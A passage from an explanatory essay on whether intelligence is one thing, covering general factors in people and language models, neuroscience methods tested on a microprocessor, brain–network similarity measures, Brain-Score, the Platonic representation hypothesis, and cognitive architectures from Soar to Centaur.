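More specifically, Barbey's theory also predicts that solving an unfamiliar problem depends on regions that can drive the brain into hard-to-reach states, while using existing knowledge depends on regions that drive it into easy-to-reach ones. Ng, Feusner and Hawco tested this in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* (2026), using data from 945 people in the same project. The measures of these two capacities each predicted both kinds of ability about equally well. Neither did much better than the summed strength of each region's connections, with which both are closely correlated.

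There is good evidence that g has no single location in the brain. Thomson would also have expected this, since his bonds could be anywhere. To support Barbey over Thomson, researchers would have to show that some property of the whole network affects g beyond what its separate connections contribute, and studies have produced conflicting results on this.

### General factors in AI models

Researchers have also run factor analyses on language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. Krakauer's method, principal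 component analysis, gives higher figures because it includes some of the variation specific to each test. On the invented table above, it would give 57 per cent instead of 44. Even so, AI models appear to have a stronger general factor than people do.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single general factor, but that factor doesn't explain all the correlations between tests. Models that did better than expected on a test of common sense tended to do worse on a test of whether they repeat popular falsehoods. A 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

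A correlation between test scores means something different across models than across people, who aren't designed to outscore those born before them. Krakauer points out that developers build every model to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping text and tune them to known benchmarks. This can make the correlation misleading. For example, if two models from 2020 score 20 and 30 respectively on one test and 30 and 20 on another, and two from 2025 score 80 and 90 on the first and 90 and 80 on the second, the correlation within each year is –1, since the model that is better at one test is worse at the other. Across all four models it is 0.95. Psychologists would have the same problem if they tested six-year-olds and twelve-year-olds together, because they would find that shoe size correlates with vocabulary when both simply increase with age.

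Krakauer therefore also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component still accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, so the passage of time can't be the whole explanation. Its share fell to 64 per cent in the period from September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. Krakauer reads this as a sign of specialisation, but that period included only four models, far too few to show it.

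Model size is a better candidate for the cause of the dominant factor. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the factor found in these studies largely reflects model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores. The dominant factor disappeared, the fit improved, and the estimated capabilities predicted results on new benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws. People's brains also differ in size, but Buchanan and colleagues put the correlation between brain volume and g at about 0.3, which would account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in g.

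So people and machines both have a general factor, but this is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. In machines we know of several causes, including size and shared training text, that have no close counterpart in people. Krakauer suggests asking how many dimensions a set of scores has, instead of whether there is a general intelligence. If $\lambda_k$ now stands for the amount of variation along the $k$th component, the effective number is

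$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

This gives about 1.2 for Krakauer's five benchmarks and 2.6 for the four invented tests above. Whether intelligence is one thing then becomes a matter of degree, though the answer still depends on which tests and models are in the table.

### Different parts, common problems

Some cognitive scientists think it is a mistake to search for one theory of intelligence. In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis quote the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl: "there is no one way the mind works". Different parts of the mind work in different ways to see a colour, plan a holiday or move an arm. Marcus and Davis conclude that any theory reducing intelligence to a single principle "is bound to fail".

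Their evidence includes the brain's more than 150 distinguishable areas and the way children learn verbs. English speakers form most past tenses by a rule, as in "walked", but must memorize others, such as "sang". Marcus and Steven Pinker argued from children's mistakes that we use a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory for irregular ones. If the past tense alone takes two mechanisms, a whole mind may take many. Further support comes from Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report with personal statements from many researchers, in which Terrence Sejnowski cites convincing evidence from Eva Fedorenko that the brain's language areas are distinct from those it uses for reasoning.

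The existence of g, the general factor of intelligence, doesn't rule out the possibility that intelligence is several different things. Expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and seats than cheap ones, so a factor analyst could extract a general factor of car quality, even though brakes and engines work differently.

The argument has held up less well as a forecast about machines. When GPT-3 was new, Marcus and Davis doubted that large networks with little built-in structure would prove flexible enough. Models of roughly that kind now write software and contribute to major proofs. They often work alongside other programs, such as the proof checker in the Riemann work, so Marcus and Davis can claim some support from these hybrids. Ali Minai, an engineer who also contributed to Fellous and colleagues' report, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Most AI systems start out uniform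 and develop specialised parts as they learn. A mind with many parts could come from a few principles of learning, just as natural selection explains both the eye and the kidney, though they work in very different ways.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, defends the idea that brains and AI systems share common principles in the same report. Birds and aeroplanes are built differently, but both have to deal with lift and friction. Similarly, he argues, brains and AI systems both have to deal with control, representation and credit assignment, which means working out which earlier steps deserve credit for a result. When the hospital newcomer reaches the canteen after nine turnings, the newcomer has to learn which of them helped. The same problem arises in working out which of a network's billions of connections to change.

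The psychologist Tom Griffiths makes a similar case in *Aerodynamics For Cognition*. He answers the common claim that nobody needs to study birds to build a jet by arguing that the structure of a bird's wing can teach us about aerodynamics, which also applies to jets. He hopes to find equally abstract mathematical principles that constrain intelligence by studying people.

This is a better reason than g for expecting some unity, because it doesn't require brains and machines to have similar parts. The Wrights' equation for lift applies to both a gull and an airliner, with different numbers. But systems that face the same problem may solve it differently. A hot-air balloon stays up by being lighter than the air it displaces, so a theory of wings doesn't explain it. The principles also can't cover every conceivable problem, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learning method that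 beats all others on average across all problems. Richards and Griffiths's argument works only if brains and machines face problems and limits similar enough for the same mathematics to be useful in studying both. Credit assignment is a promising case, because engineers have a very successful solution to it and neuroscientists are still looking for the brain's.

### Studying generality instead

Intelligence may not be one thing, so researchers could instead study breadth of performance, which Dhar and colleagues call generality. This requires neither a hidden property nor a fixed list of tests. They illustrate the point with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.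 The third trains the robot on all three sports, and it learns a representation that transfers flexibly between them.

The thought experiment can't be evidence against athletic intelligence, because it starts from the assumption that there is none. The successful robot also has something very like athletic intelligence. Its representation helps with handball, badminton and polo, so it is a hidden property that produces breadth, which is what the second engineer was looking for.

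Average scores can also hide important differences, as Dhar and colleagues recognise. One system may fail only on the hardest tasks while another, with the same average, fails on some of the easiest. They therefore plot success against difficulty. If $\psi(h)$ is a system's rate of success on tasks of difficulty $h$, and $\bar h$ is the average difficulty weighted by success, they define its spread $S$ and generality $\Gamma$ as

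$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar h)^2\, \psi(h)\, dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

A high $\Gamma$ is meant to pick out systems that succeed reliably up to some level of difficulty and then decline cleanly. But suppose a system solves everything up to difficulty $H$ and nothing beyond it. Then $\bar h = H/2$ and $S^2 = H^3/12$. Doubling $H$ makes $S$ about 2.8 times as large, so a system that can do everything its rival can, plus tasks up to twice as hard, gets only about a third of its rival's $\Gamma$. A measure of how sharply success falls off at a system's limit would avoid this.

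Even a better formula would not explain a system's generality. Two systems could handle the same range of tasks, one because it had learned a method that carries over to new tasks and the other because it had practised each task separately. They would perform differently on a task outside that range, and a researcher would need to know what each had learned to predict how.

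## Why findings from different methods do not combine

To find out what a system has learned, researchers usually have to look inside it. Neuroscientists can trace the connections between cells, record their activity, or disable part of a brain and see what goes wrong. Each method produces a different kind of finding. Nobody can check whether the findings together give the right account of a brain, because nobody has that account to compare them with, although engineers do have one for some machines.

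### A chip that engineers already understand

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor. Versions of it ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing, and treated the three games as the chip's behaviour.

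Most computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would produce anything like this description.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" imitated studies of brain damage by disabling a simulated chip's transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors kept all three test games from starting. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference. The transistors that stopped only one game do small, general jobs that this game needs and the others don't, so it would be wrong to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. For example, if a fault stops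 an adder from carrying a 1 to the next column, a game that never has to carry a 1 there while starting up will still run normally.

Jonas and Kording also recorded when each transistor switched on, as if it were a neuron firing, and compared this with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness, much like neurons in the visual parts of the brain. None of the five they examined directly helped set the brightness. These transistors probably just switched more often at some stages of the game than at others.

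An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types based on their wiring. One type contained the transistors that hold information from one moment to the next. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the sorting gave no hint of what the region computes. Other methods tested for influence between regions by checking whether past activity in one helps to predict activity in another. They correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but when the chip ran the game Pitfall, they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

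Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six signals with a list of 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for a brain.

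Suppose a transistor is essential only to Donkey Kong, is most active for bright dots, and has been grouped with the inverters by the algorithm. All three findings could be true without showing that the transistor belongs to an adder. Someone who knew what an adder is could use all three, because they would know what wiring to look for, which numbers to feed in and what should go wrong when a part fails. Jonas and Kording make this point themselves. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also concludes that the study lacked theory rather than data, since nothing in it specified which structures do which computations. However, the missing theory is about computer processors, so it is much narrower than a theory of intelligence.

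### Whether the test was fair

In the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a brain, a chip responds to the same situation in the same way every time. Brain circuits can also take over from one another, and they change whenever the animal learns. A chip can run any program, whereas evolution has made human brains very good at particular things, such as spotting an angry face.

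Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor where a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, nothing in it is random, and they could manipulate any part. This reply is convincing about redundancy. If one circuit can take over from another, behaviour may survive damage to the part that normally produces it. The reply is less convincing about specialisation. A search for transistors specific to Donkey Kong was bound to fail in a general-purpose machine, but a search for a brain region devoted to faces might succeed, although it wouldn't explain how the region recognises a face.

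Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the damage experiment on a more brain-like system, a small network evolved in simulation to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Removing one neuron, with all 11 of its connections, hardly affected the score, yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than any other single cut. Looking at each result separately does not explain how both can be true.

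The team then disabled many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. To find it, you add the parts in a random order, note how much the score changes when a particular part is added, and average over many orders. Suppose a network scores 100 if either of two neurons is working and 0 if neither is. Removing just one neuron changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. But whichever neuron is added first raises the score by 100 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 50. In the team's network, the neuron that had seemed unimportant had the highest Shapley value.

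A better method can sometimes reconcile findings without a theory of intelligence, but it can't show what the important parts are for. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the circuit to find that the most important connections were those through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), the neurologist John Krakauer (not the Krakauer who analysed general factors in AI models), Ghazanfar and colleagues object instead that the chip study tested no hypothesis about behaviour. It recorded ten seconds of a game that nobody was playing, which barely counts as behaviour. They doubt that a complete recording of somebody playing would have helped, because it would contain countless patterns and no reason to prefer one to another. An engineer who wanted to copy the console would first study how the figures in the game move, what scores points and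 what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip contributes.

Krakauer and colleagues give a good example of this approach from barn owls, which can find the source of a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, by at most about 0.15 milliseconds if the ears are five centimetres apart. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could use this difference. Signals from both ears travel to a row of cells along paths that take different times, and each cell fires only when its two signals arrive together. If the left ear's signal starts 0.1 milliseconds earlier, the cell that fires is the one whose path from the left ear takes 0.1 milliseconds longer than its path from the right ear. The position of the active cell therefore gives the direction of the sound.

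Biologists later found delay paths and coincidence detectors of this kind in the owl. Jeffress's proposal let them use measurements of how long a signal takes to travel along a nerve fibre as evidence about how an owl hunts. Without it, they might have learned only about the fibres themselves. The proposal united several kinds of evidence about one ability in some birds, but gerbils turned out to solve the same problem by a different procedure, with different circuits, so explaining their ability required another proposal.

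More complete data may not make up for the lack of a theory. Biologists know every cell and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but their understanding of its behaviour is still frustratingly incomplete, according to Krakauer and colleagues. For the same reason, participants in a workshop that Fellous and colleagues reported on wanted new theoretical frameworks, along with models that combine many kinds of data and predict the results of new experiments.

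Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, is more hopeful about working upwards from the parts. Jonas and Kording broke transistors, but they didn't set the inputs of small circuits and watch the outputs. Someone who did could learn how one transistor works, then a logic gate, then an adder. This would probably succeed on the chip. Benster admits it is harder with a brain, because we don't know what its modules are or whether they form a hierarchy. In one experiment Benster describes, Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of cells in young zebrafish. When they destroyed cells in an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

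### Two ways to compare a brain with a network

Researchers can also compare a brain with an artificial network that does a similar task. They show the same pictures to a monkey and to the network, record the monkey's neurons and the network's units, and calculate how well the two sets of responses match. There are two common ways to do the calculation.

Linear regression tests whether the network's units can predict each neuron. For every neuron, a program finds the weights that make a sum of the units' responses,

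$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \cdots$$

as close as possible to the neuron's response $y$ on most of the pictures. It then uses the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures, and correlates the predictions with the recordings. The score is usually the median correlation over all the neurons.

The other method doesn't match units to neurons. It makes a table for each system, with a row and a column for every picture, showing how alike the system's responses to each pair of pictures are. Then it compares the tables. One popular version is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If $K$ is the network's table and $L$ is the brain's, both calculated from responses measured relative to their averages, then

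$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the two tables have the same pattern.

These methods can disagree badly. Here are invented responses to four pictures.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on the left | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog on the right | 3 | –1 | 1 | –3 |
| Car on the left | –3 | 1 | –1 | 3 |
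| Car on the right | –3 | –1 | –1 | –3 |

Neuron 1's activity is always a third of unit 1's, and neuron 2's activity is always three times unit 2's. Regression therefore predicts both neurons perfectly and gives a score of 1.

Each entry in the similarity tables is the product of a unit's responses to two pictures, summed over all units. For the two dogs, the network's entry is $3 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1) = 8$, which means its responses to them are alike. The brain's entry is $1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-3) = -8$, which means its responses are very different. For the dog and the car on the left, the network's entry is $-8$ and the brain's is $8$. The CKA of the full tables is $288/1312$, or about 0.22. An older method, which correlates the distances between different pictures, gives –0.32 with squared distances.

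These scores are all valid. Regression shows that the network contains all the information needed to predict the neurons' responses. The similarity tables show that the network groups pictures mostly by what they contain, while the brain groups them mostly by where the contents appear. Two laboratories using different methods could therefore study the same network and the same brain, and one could report that the network is an excellent model while the other reports that it is a poor one.

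In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested both methods as Jonas and Kording had tested theirs, on a system whose design they knew. They replaced the brain with an artificial network and used each method to find which of six designs matched it best. The six always included the right design, with different random starting values in nearly every case, and there was no noise. Regression usually picked the right design, but it picked a wrong one for several layers in three of the networks. In one case it mistook a network that passes signals only forwards for one with feedback. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a monkey would have concluded that its brain relies on feedback. CKA picked the right design for the networks tested, sometimes by a narrow margin.

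### Brain-Score

Researchers built Brain-Score to rank networks by how closely they resemble the primate visual system. The original design, in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), used 2,560 pictures, each showing an object pasted onto an unrelated natural background. Monkeys saw each picture for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage where neurons respond to whole objects. A network's overall score averaged four others. Two measured how well it predicted the V4 and IT recordings by regression, one compared its choices with those of people asked to name the object, and one tested whether it predicted when the IT activity made the object's category clear.

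*Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) reports that Brain-Score had 33 benchmarks, including some for earlier visual areas and the properties of single neurons. Its comparison with people is based on which objects a network gets wrong rather than how many, so a network can't do well on it just by being accurate.

The differences behind Brain-Score rankings can be tiny. When Han and colleagues compared many designs on its recordings, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. Networks that process pictures in very different ways did almost equally well after training on the same large set of photographs. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where networks with known properties of V1 built in did clearly better. The scores can therefore distinguish a better model when the difference is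 large enough.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a network may predict neurons or behaviour well by using features of the pictures that people don't use. Suppose a neuron responds to an object's shape and a network unit responds only to its texture. In ordinary photographs shape and texture nearly always go together, since things shaped like dogs have fur. If they agree in 95 pictures out of 100, and we code each response as 1 or –1, the unit and the neuron will correlate at about $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, which is a very high score even though the neuron doesn't respond to texture.

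Researchers can find out which features a network uses by separating them. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People called it a cat, while standard networks of the time classified it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run more experiments like this, changing one feature at a time, and to rely less on average scores over photographs. Brain-Score shows objects on unrelated backgrounds, which helps a little because a network can't recognise a boat by the water around it, but this doesn't separate the boat's shape from its surface texture. Adding more photographs wouldn't help either if shape and texture go together in those too.

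### Whether networks and brains are converging

Different networks often end up with similar internal patterns. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported that this similarity has grown over time, and that it holds even between networks that learn from pictures and networks that learn from text. The larger the networks are, the more closely they match in which things they represent as similar. The paper suggests that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, because pictures and sentences both come from the same world. The name refers to Plato, who thought that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

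If the hypothesis is right, and if brains are approaching the same model, psychologists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers would have a specific thing to study in common. The hypothesis would also count as a theory, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from it. Models should resemble brain activity more closely if they are larger, if they learn a wider range of tasks, and if they learn from both pictures and text rather than only one.

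But testing such predictions requires a measure that doesn't favour large models anyway. Suppose two networks have $p$ units each and respond completely at random to $n$ pictures. They have nothing in common, yet their expected CKA is approximately

$$\frac{p}{p + n}$$

With 100 pictures and ten units each, that is 0.09. With 1,000 units each it is 0.91, because random patterns over so many units make every picture look about equally different from every other in both networks. Researchers can avoid this problem by listing, say, the ten pictures that each network treats as most like a given picture, and counting how many are on both lists. By chance the lists would share about one in ten, however many units there are. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) relies mainly on this kind of measure.

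Comparisons of trained models also need to control for similarity that existed before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion adjustable numbers. Their CKA was 0.864 before training, when their connections were still random, and 0.612 afterward. Untrained models contain no information about the world, so their similarity must come from something else, such as a shared design. Training may still add similarity of its own, replacing a large resemblance due to design with a smaller one due to the world. But a score of 0.612 alone is not good evidence that the models represent the world in similar ways.

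The trained models were also more similar in how they represented their inputs than in what they did with them. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares this with mammals, whose early visual areas contain much the same edge detectors, while the systems they use to plan and move differ a lot from species to species. If the similarity stopped at representations, that would be a problem for a theory of intelligence, because two people could have the same mental map of a hospital and still choose their routes differently, one by mentally searching through the corridors and the other with a successor representation.

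*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers also don't agree on what the models are converging to. It adds that a network's internal patterns depend on the data it is processing as well as on the network, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain why the patterns match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative.

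*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which better statistics wouldn't fix. Suppose the same pattern appears in a brain and in a network whenever a dog is in view, and also whenever a fox is in view at dusk. The pattern could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk, with none. The correlation is the same either way, so a measure built on correlations can't distinguish the two. How the system uses the pattern might settle the question, for example whether it corrects itself when the fox comes closer. The paper suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, that different models may converge on the statistical structure of whatever produces their observations.

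This modest version is easier to believe and would still be useful, but it leaves open whether the convergence comes from the world or from the people who produced the data. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take. Systems with different designs, different experience and bodies of their own would provide better evidence. Models that predict the results of actions are the most like a person learning their way around a building, but there has been little work even on these, according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*.

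Even if two systems arrived at identical representations, they might have learned them in different ways, just as a child and a cash register can reach the same total by different procedures. A shared representation would be evidence that the problem has few good solutions, which bears on Marr's first question, what the system has to do and why. It would be much weaker evidence about the procedure the system follows or the parts that carry it out.

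### From a principle to a single neuron

Both measures can also give a perfect score to two systems that differ in an important way. Suppose two neurons encode two unrelated quantities, $a$ and $b$, each spread evenly between –1 and 1. One neuron could encode $a$ and the other $b$, or each could encode a mixture, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ in one and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ in the other. Regression can predict each arrangement perfectly from the other, and their similarity tables are identical.

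A brain has a reason to prefer one of them. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that firing costs energy. To keep its rate from going below zero, a neuron that encodes only $a$ has to add 1 to its response. A neuron that encodes the mixture has to add $\sqrt{2}$. If the cost is the average squared rate, the totals for the two neurons are

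$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 1\right) \approx 2.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 2\right) \approx 4.7$$

so mixing costs 75 per cent more. An efficient brain should give each quantity its own neuron. Biologists do find cells with separate jobs in the regions that track an animal's position, and networks trained under similar limits develop them too.

A fact about energy and a fact about the task together predict what an electrode should record from one cell, so a recording can be evidence against the whole explanation. If $a$ and $b$ rarely take extreme values at the same time, mixing uses less energy and the cells should separate less neatly. Whittington and Dorrell think that adding a few such limits to a neural network and a task may explain a surprising amount about how brains compute.

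They also say that their thesis is far from proven. It has worked best for brain regions involved in navigation and memory, where researchers have a fairly good idea of what the brain is computing. In vision, where Brain-Score has its 33 benchmarks, researchers often don't know what the task is.

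## Single models of all cognition, from Soar to Centaur

Psychologists often build a separate model for each task they set. Allen Newell thought this made their models too easy to fit to data. A psychologist could build one model of mental addition and another of memory for lists without asking whether the same mind could do both. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell called for a single set of mechanisms to account for problem solving, memory, language, perception and eventually daydreaming.

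He called such a set a cognitive architecture. It consists of fixed memories, processes and control rules. To model a new task, a researcher may add knowledge, such as how to carry a 1, but cannot change the architecture. A result about memory can then count against a model of arithmetic, because models of all tasks use the same memory.

Herbert Simon, who had worked with Newell since the 1950s, preferred what sociologists call theories of the middle range, each covering one family of tasks. One example is his and Edward Feigenbaum's program EPAM, which simulates how people memorise nonsense syllables. It checks only as many letters as it needs to tell the syllables apart, so it confuses similar ones, as people do. Simon expected general principles to emerge from a collection of such programs. He also argued that evolution tends to produce systems whose parts work almost independently. If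 the mind is like that, psychologists lose little by studying the parts separately. Newell thought they lost a great deal, because too many models fit the data from any one task.

### Adding 28 and 35

The two best-known architectures are Soar, developed by Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson. ACT-R has one long-term memory for facts and another for rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". A small working memory holds the current goal, the numbers it is working with and the last fact retrieved. About every 50 milliseconds, the program compares its rules with working memory and carries out one that matches. If several match, it usually picks the one that has worked best in the past.

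A simplified ACT-R model could add 28 and 35 like this.

| Step | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule: to add a column, look up the sum of its digits | Request for 8 + 5 |
| 2 | Memory for facts | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| 3 | Rule: if the sum is over 9, note its last digit, carry 1 and go to the next column | Last digit 3, carry 1 |
| 4 | Rule: to add a column, look up the sum of its digits | Request for 2 + 3 |
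| 5 | Memory for facts | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 6 | Rule: if there is a 1 to carry, look up the sum plus 1 | Request for 5 + 1 |
| 7 | Memory for facts | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 8 | Rule: if no columns are left, give the answer | 63 |

The five rules take a quarter of a second. If each retrieval takes 0.3 seconds, the whole sum takes 1.15 seconds, not counting the time to read the numbers and say the answer. Adding 28 and 31 needs no carrying, which saves one rule and one retrieval, so people should be about 0.35 seconds faster, which a psychologist can test by timing them.

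Retrieval times depend on practice. If someone used a fact $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ seconds ago, its activation $A$ and the time $T$ to retrieve it are, leaving out context and random noise,

$$A = \ln \sum_k t_k^{-0.5}, \qquad T = F e^{-A}$$

where $F$ is a constant. Suppose a child used 8 + 5 = 13 a hundred seconds ago and again 25 seconds ago. The sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, three times what the first use alone would give, so the child should recall the fact three times as fast. After five minutes of doing something else, the sum falls to about 0.11 and recall takes nearly three times as long.

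ACT-R also learns by merging rules. After enough practice, steps 1 to 3 become a single rule, "if the digits are 8 and 5, note 3 and carry 1", which needs no retrieval. Soar learns in a similar way when it reaches an impasse, such as having no rule for 8 + 5. It then works on a smaller problem, such as counting up from 8. When the count reaches 13, Soar stores the result as a new rule, so it doesn't have to count next time.

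### What the architectures achieved

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom described what many architectures shared and called it a standard model of the mind. Researchers later renamed it the Common Model of Cognition. In it, working memory connects perception, action, memory for facts and memory for rules. Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks. They matched each component to a brain region and estimated how the regions influenced one another. The Common Model's connections fitted the data better than six layouts taken from neuroscience. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) points out that these predictions required no programming or added knowledge. But the test covered only the connections between a few large regions, so it did not show whether the brain matches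 rules 20 times a second.

The architectures have had practical successes too. Anderson's group used ACT-R to build mathematics tutors that keep track of which rules a pupil has learned, and Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a US military exercise.

Neither architecture has become the unified theory Newell wanted. Rosenbloom says Soar gave up some accuracy to cover more tasks, while ACT-R put accuracy about people first. He concedes that no theory of either kind has been "terribly good" at producing one system that is accurate across many domains. A large part of the problem is that researchers usually write the knowledge for each task by hand as new rules, so much of the explanation comes from those rules rather than from the architecture. If someone adds 28 and 35 by rounding 28 up to 30, for example, the modeller can write rules for that too. Some projects avoid this by having a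 single system learn many tasks from a human instructor, but they are exceptions.

### Centaur

Language models already have the broad knowledge that Soar and ACT-R lack. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained one such language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what people do in experiments, and called the result Centaur.

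The Psych-101 dataset covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. It records each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, often with simulated slot machines.

Llama has about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Binz and colleagues left these alone and added a small correction to each layer of the network:

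$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

Here $X$ is the layer's input, $Y$ its output, $W$ the original parameters and $\alpha$ a constant. The matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$ contain the new parameters and are very narrow. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, $W$ has 67 million entries, while $L_1$ and $L_2$ together have 131,000. The new parameters make up 0.15 per cent of the model. Training took five days on a single graphics processor and scored the model only on its predictions of human responses.

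The main test used the 10 per cent of participants whose data the team had kept out of training. If a model gives probability $p$ to the choice a person made, its error on that choice is $-\ln p$. The table shows average errors for Centaur, the original Llama and specialised cognitive models.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
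| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to what people did, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama. It predicted behaviour better than the specialised models in every experiment but one.

The other rows show how well Centaur generalised. The new cover story replaced the spaceships in the two-step task with magic carpets. In the usual version, players choose a spaceship and land on a planet where they may find treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. After finding treasure on an unusual flight, a model-free learner picks the same ship again, while a model-based learner switches to the ship that normally goes to that planet. The third row comes from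 an experiment with three options, whereas Psych-101 contains only versions with two options or more than three. The last row covers a kind of reasoning that the team deliberately left out of the training data.

The comparison puts the specialised models at a greater disadvantage than it seems to. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately, but here one set of parameters had to fit everyone. In the test with three options, the specialised model used parameters from a two-option experiment. Its error was barely below the $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ that random guessing would give. Beating that model was therefore not much of an achievement, though Centaur also beat Llama by a wide margin.

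Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In the horizon task, where people choose between two slot machines and explore more if they have more turns left, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, as people's do. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make that choice.

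### What Centaur learned

People tend to repeat their choices, so a model can predict many of them from the earlier ones alone. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, and did worse than them on other tasks when it wasn't given the earlier choices.

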